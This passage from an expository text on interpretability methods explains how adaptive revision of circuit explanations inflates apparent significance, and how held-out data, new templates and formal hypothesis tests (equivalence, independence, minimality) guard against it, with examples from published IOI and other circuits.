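Now suppose the researcher uses the results to improve the explanation. The researcher reverses any guess that agreed on fewer than 50 prompts, so "mentions a place" becomes "doesn't mention a place". The revised guesses agree on about 54 prompts each. The researcher then combines them into one rule, which predicts a strong response whenever most of the 49 revised guesses do. On average, this rule agrees with the head on 71 of the 100 prompts. The probability of doing that well by chance appears to be about 0.00002, which easily passes a correction for 50 tests, but the rule would be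 right only half the time on new prompts.

The correction fails because it counts only the tests the researcher ran, not the ones they might have run. Each of the 49 guesses could have been reversed or left alone, depending on the results, so the final rule was one of 2^49 possibilities, or more than 500 trillion. This branching lets a short sequence of experiments replace an enormous fixed list, but it also makes it easier for researchers to fool themselves.

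Statisticians call this the problem of adaptive data analysis. The simplest protection is to set some data aside and test the final explanation on it once. This stops working if the researcher revises the explanation after seeing the result and tests it on the same data again, because the held-out data has then influenced the explanation. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed an algorithm for reusing held-out data. It compares each result on the exploratory data with the result on the held-out data. If they roughly agree, it reports only the exploratory result. If they don't, it reports the held-out result with random noise added. The researcher learns so little about the held-out data that it remains useful for many rounds of testing.

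Interpretability researchers rarely need anything so elaborate, because new prompts are easy to generate. The IOI study's 15 templates and 100 names can produce at least 148,500 different sentences. A researcher can explore with a few hundred, revise the explanation as often as necessary, and then generate a new set for each serious test.

However, testing on new sentences from old templates only guards against chance results. An explanation that depends on something all 15 templates share will pass every time. Holding back whole templates is a harder test, and so is using ordinary text, as Haklay and colleagues did with head 2.6.

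Fixed batteries also need held-out data, since any method that keeps the highest-scoring connections may keep some that scored highly by luck. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* split the 1,500 sequences for each set of words into 1,050 for extracting circuits, 225 for choosing ACDC's threshold and 225 for the final evaluation. Wu and Barez chose the best of ten circuits for a single prompt and had no other examples of that prompt to test it on, so the circuit they chose might have matched the model's answer by coincidence.

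They therefore looked for other evidence. For one IOI prompt, they compared circuits of 500 connections each and found 66 connections common to all of them. They also tested GPT-2 small on 32 prompts where it strongly favoured the stereotypical gender. They identified gender-related features in the best and worst circuit for each prompt, then set those features to zero. The bias started at 0.542 and fell by 0.063 when the features came from the best circuits, compared with 0.011 when they came from the worst. The effect was modest, but the bias measurement had not been used to choose the circuits.

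### Formal tests of a finished circuit

Researchers can also write the statistical tests before they have a circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests that apply to any circuit:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has been removed, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
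- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than a useless one.

The third test needs examples of useless connections. Shi and colleagues made them by adding a random path to the circuit, removing one of the connections that path had added, and measuring how much performance changed. They did this 10,000 times for the IOI circuit, then compared these changes with the effect of removing each real connection. They also corrected for the number of connections tested. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 connections, so testing them all would lower the significance cutoff from 0.05 to about 0.00005.

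Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two from Tracr models passed all three tests. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and year-comparison circuits failed all three. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the year-comparison circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

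The researchers also ran an easier test, comparing each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and year-comparison circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their faithfulness wasn't just chance. But neither was a complete and minimal account of the behaviour it was meant to explain.

A circuit can also pass these tests and still be wrong. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the data don't reveal a problem, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real fault. All three tests use prompts from the task's own dataset, so they could miss a failure on a kind of sentence that the dataset doesn't include.
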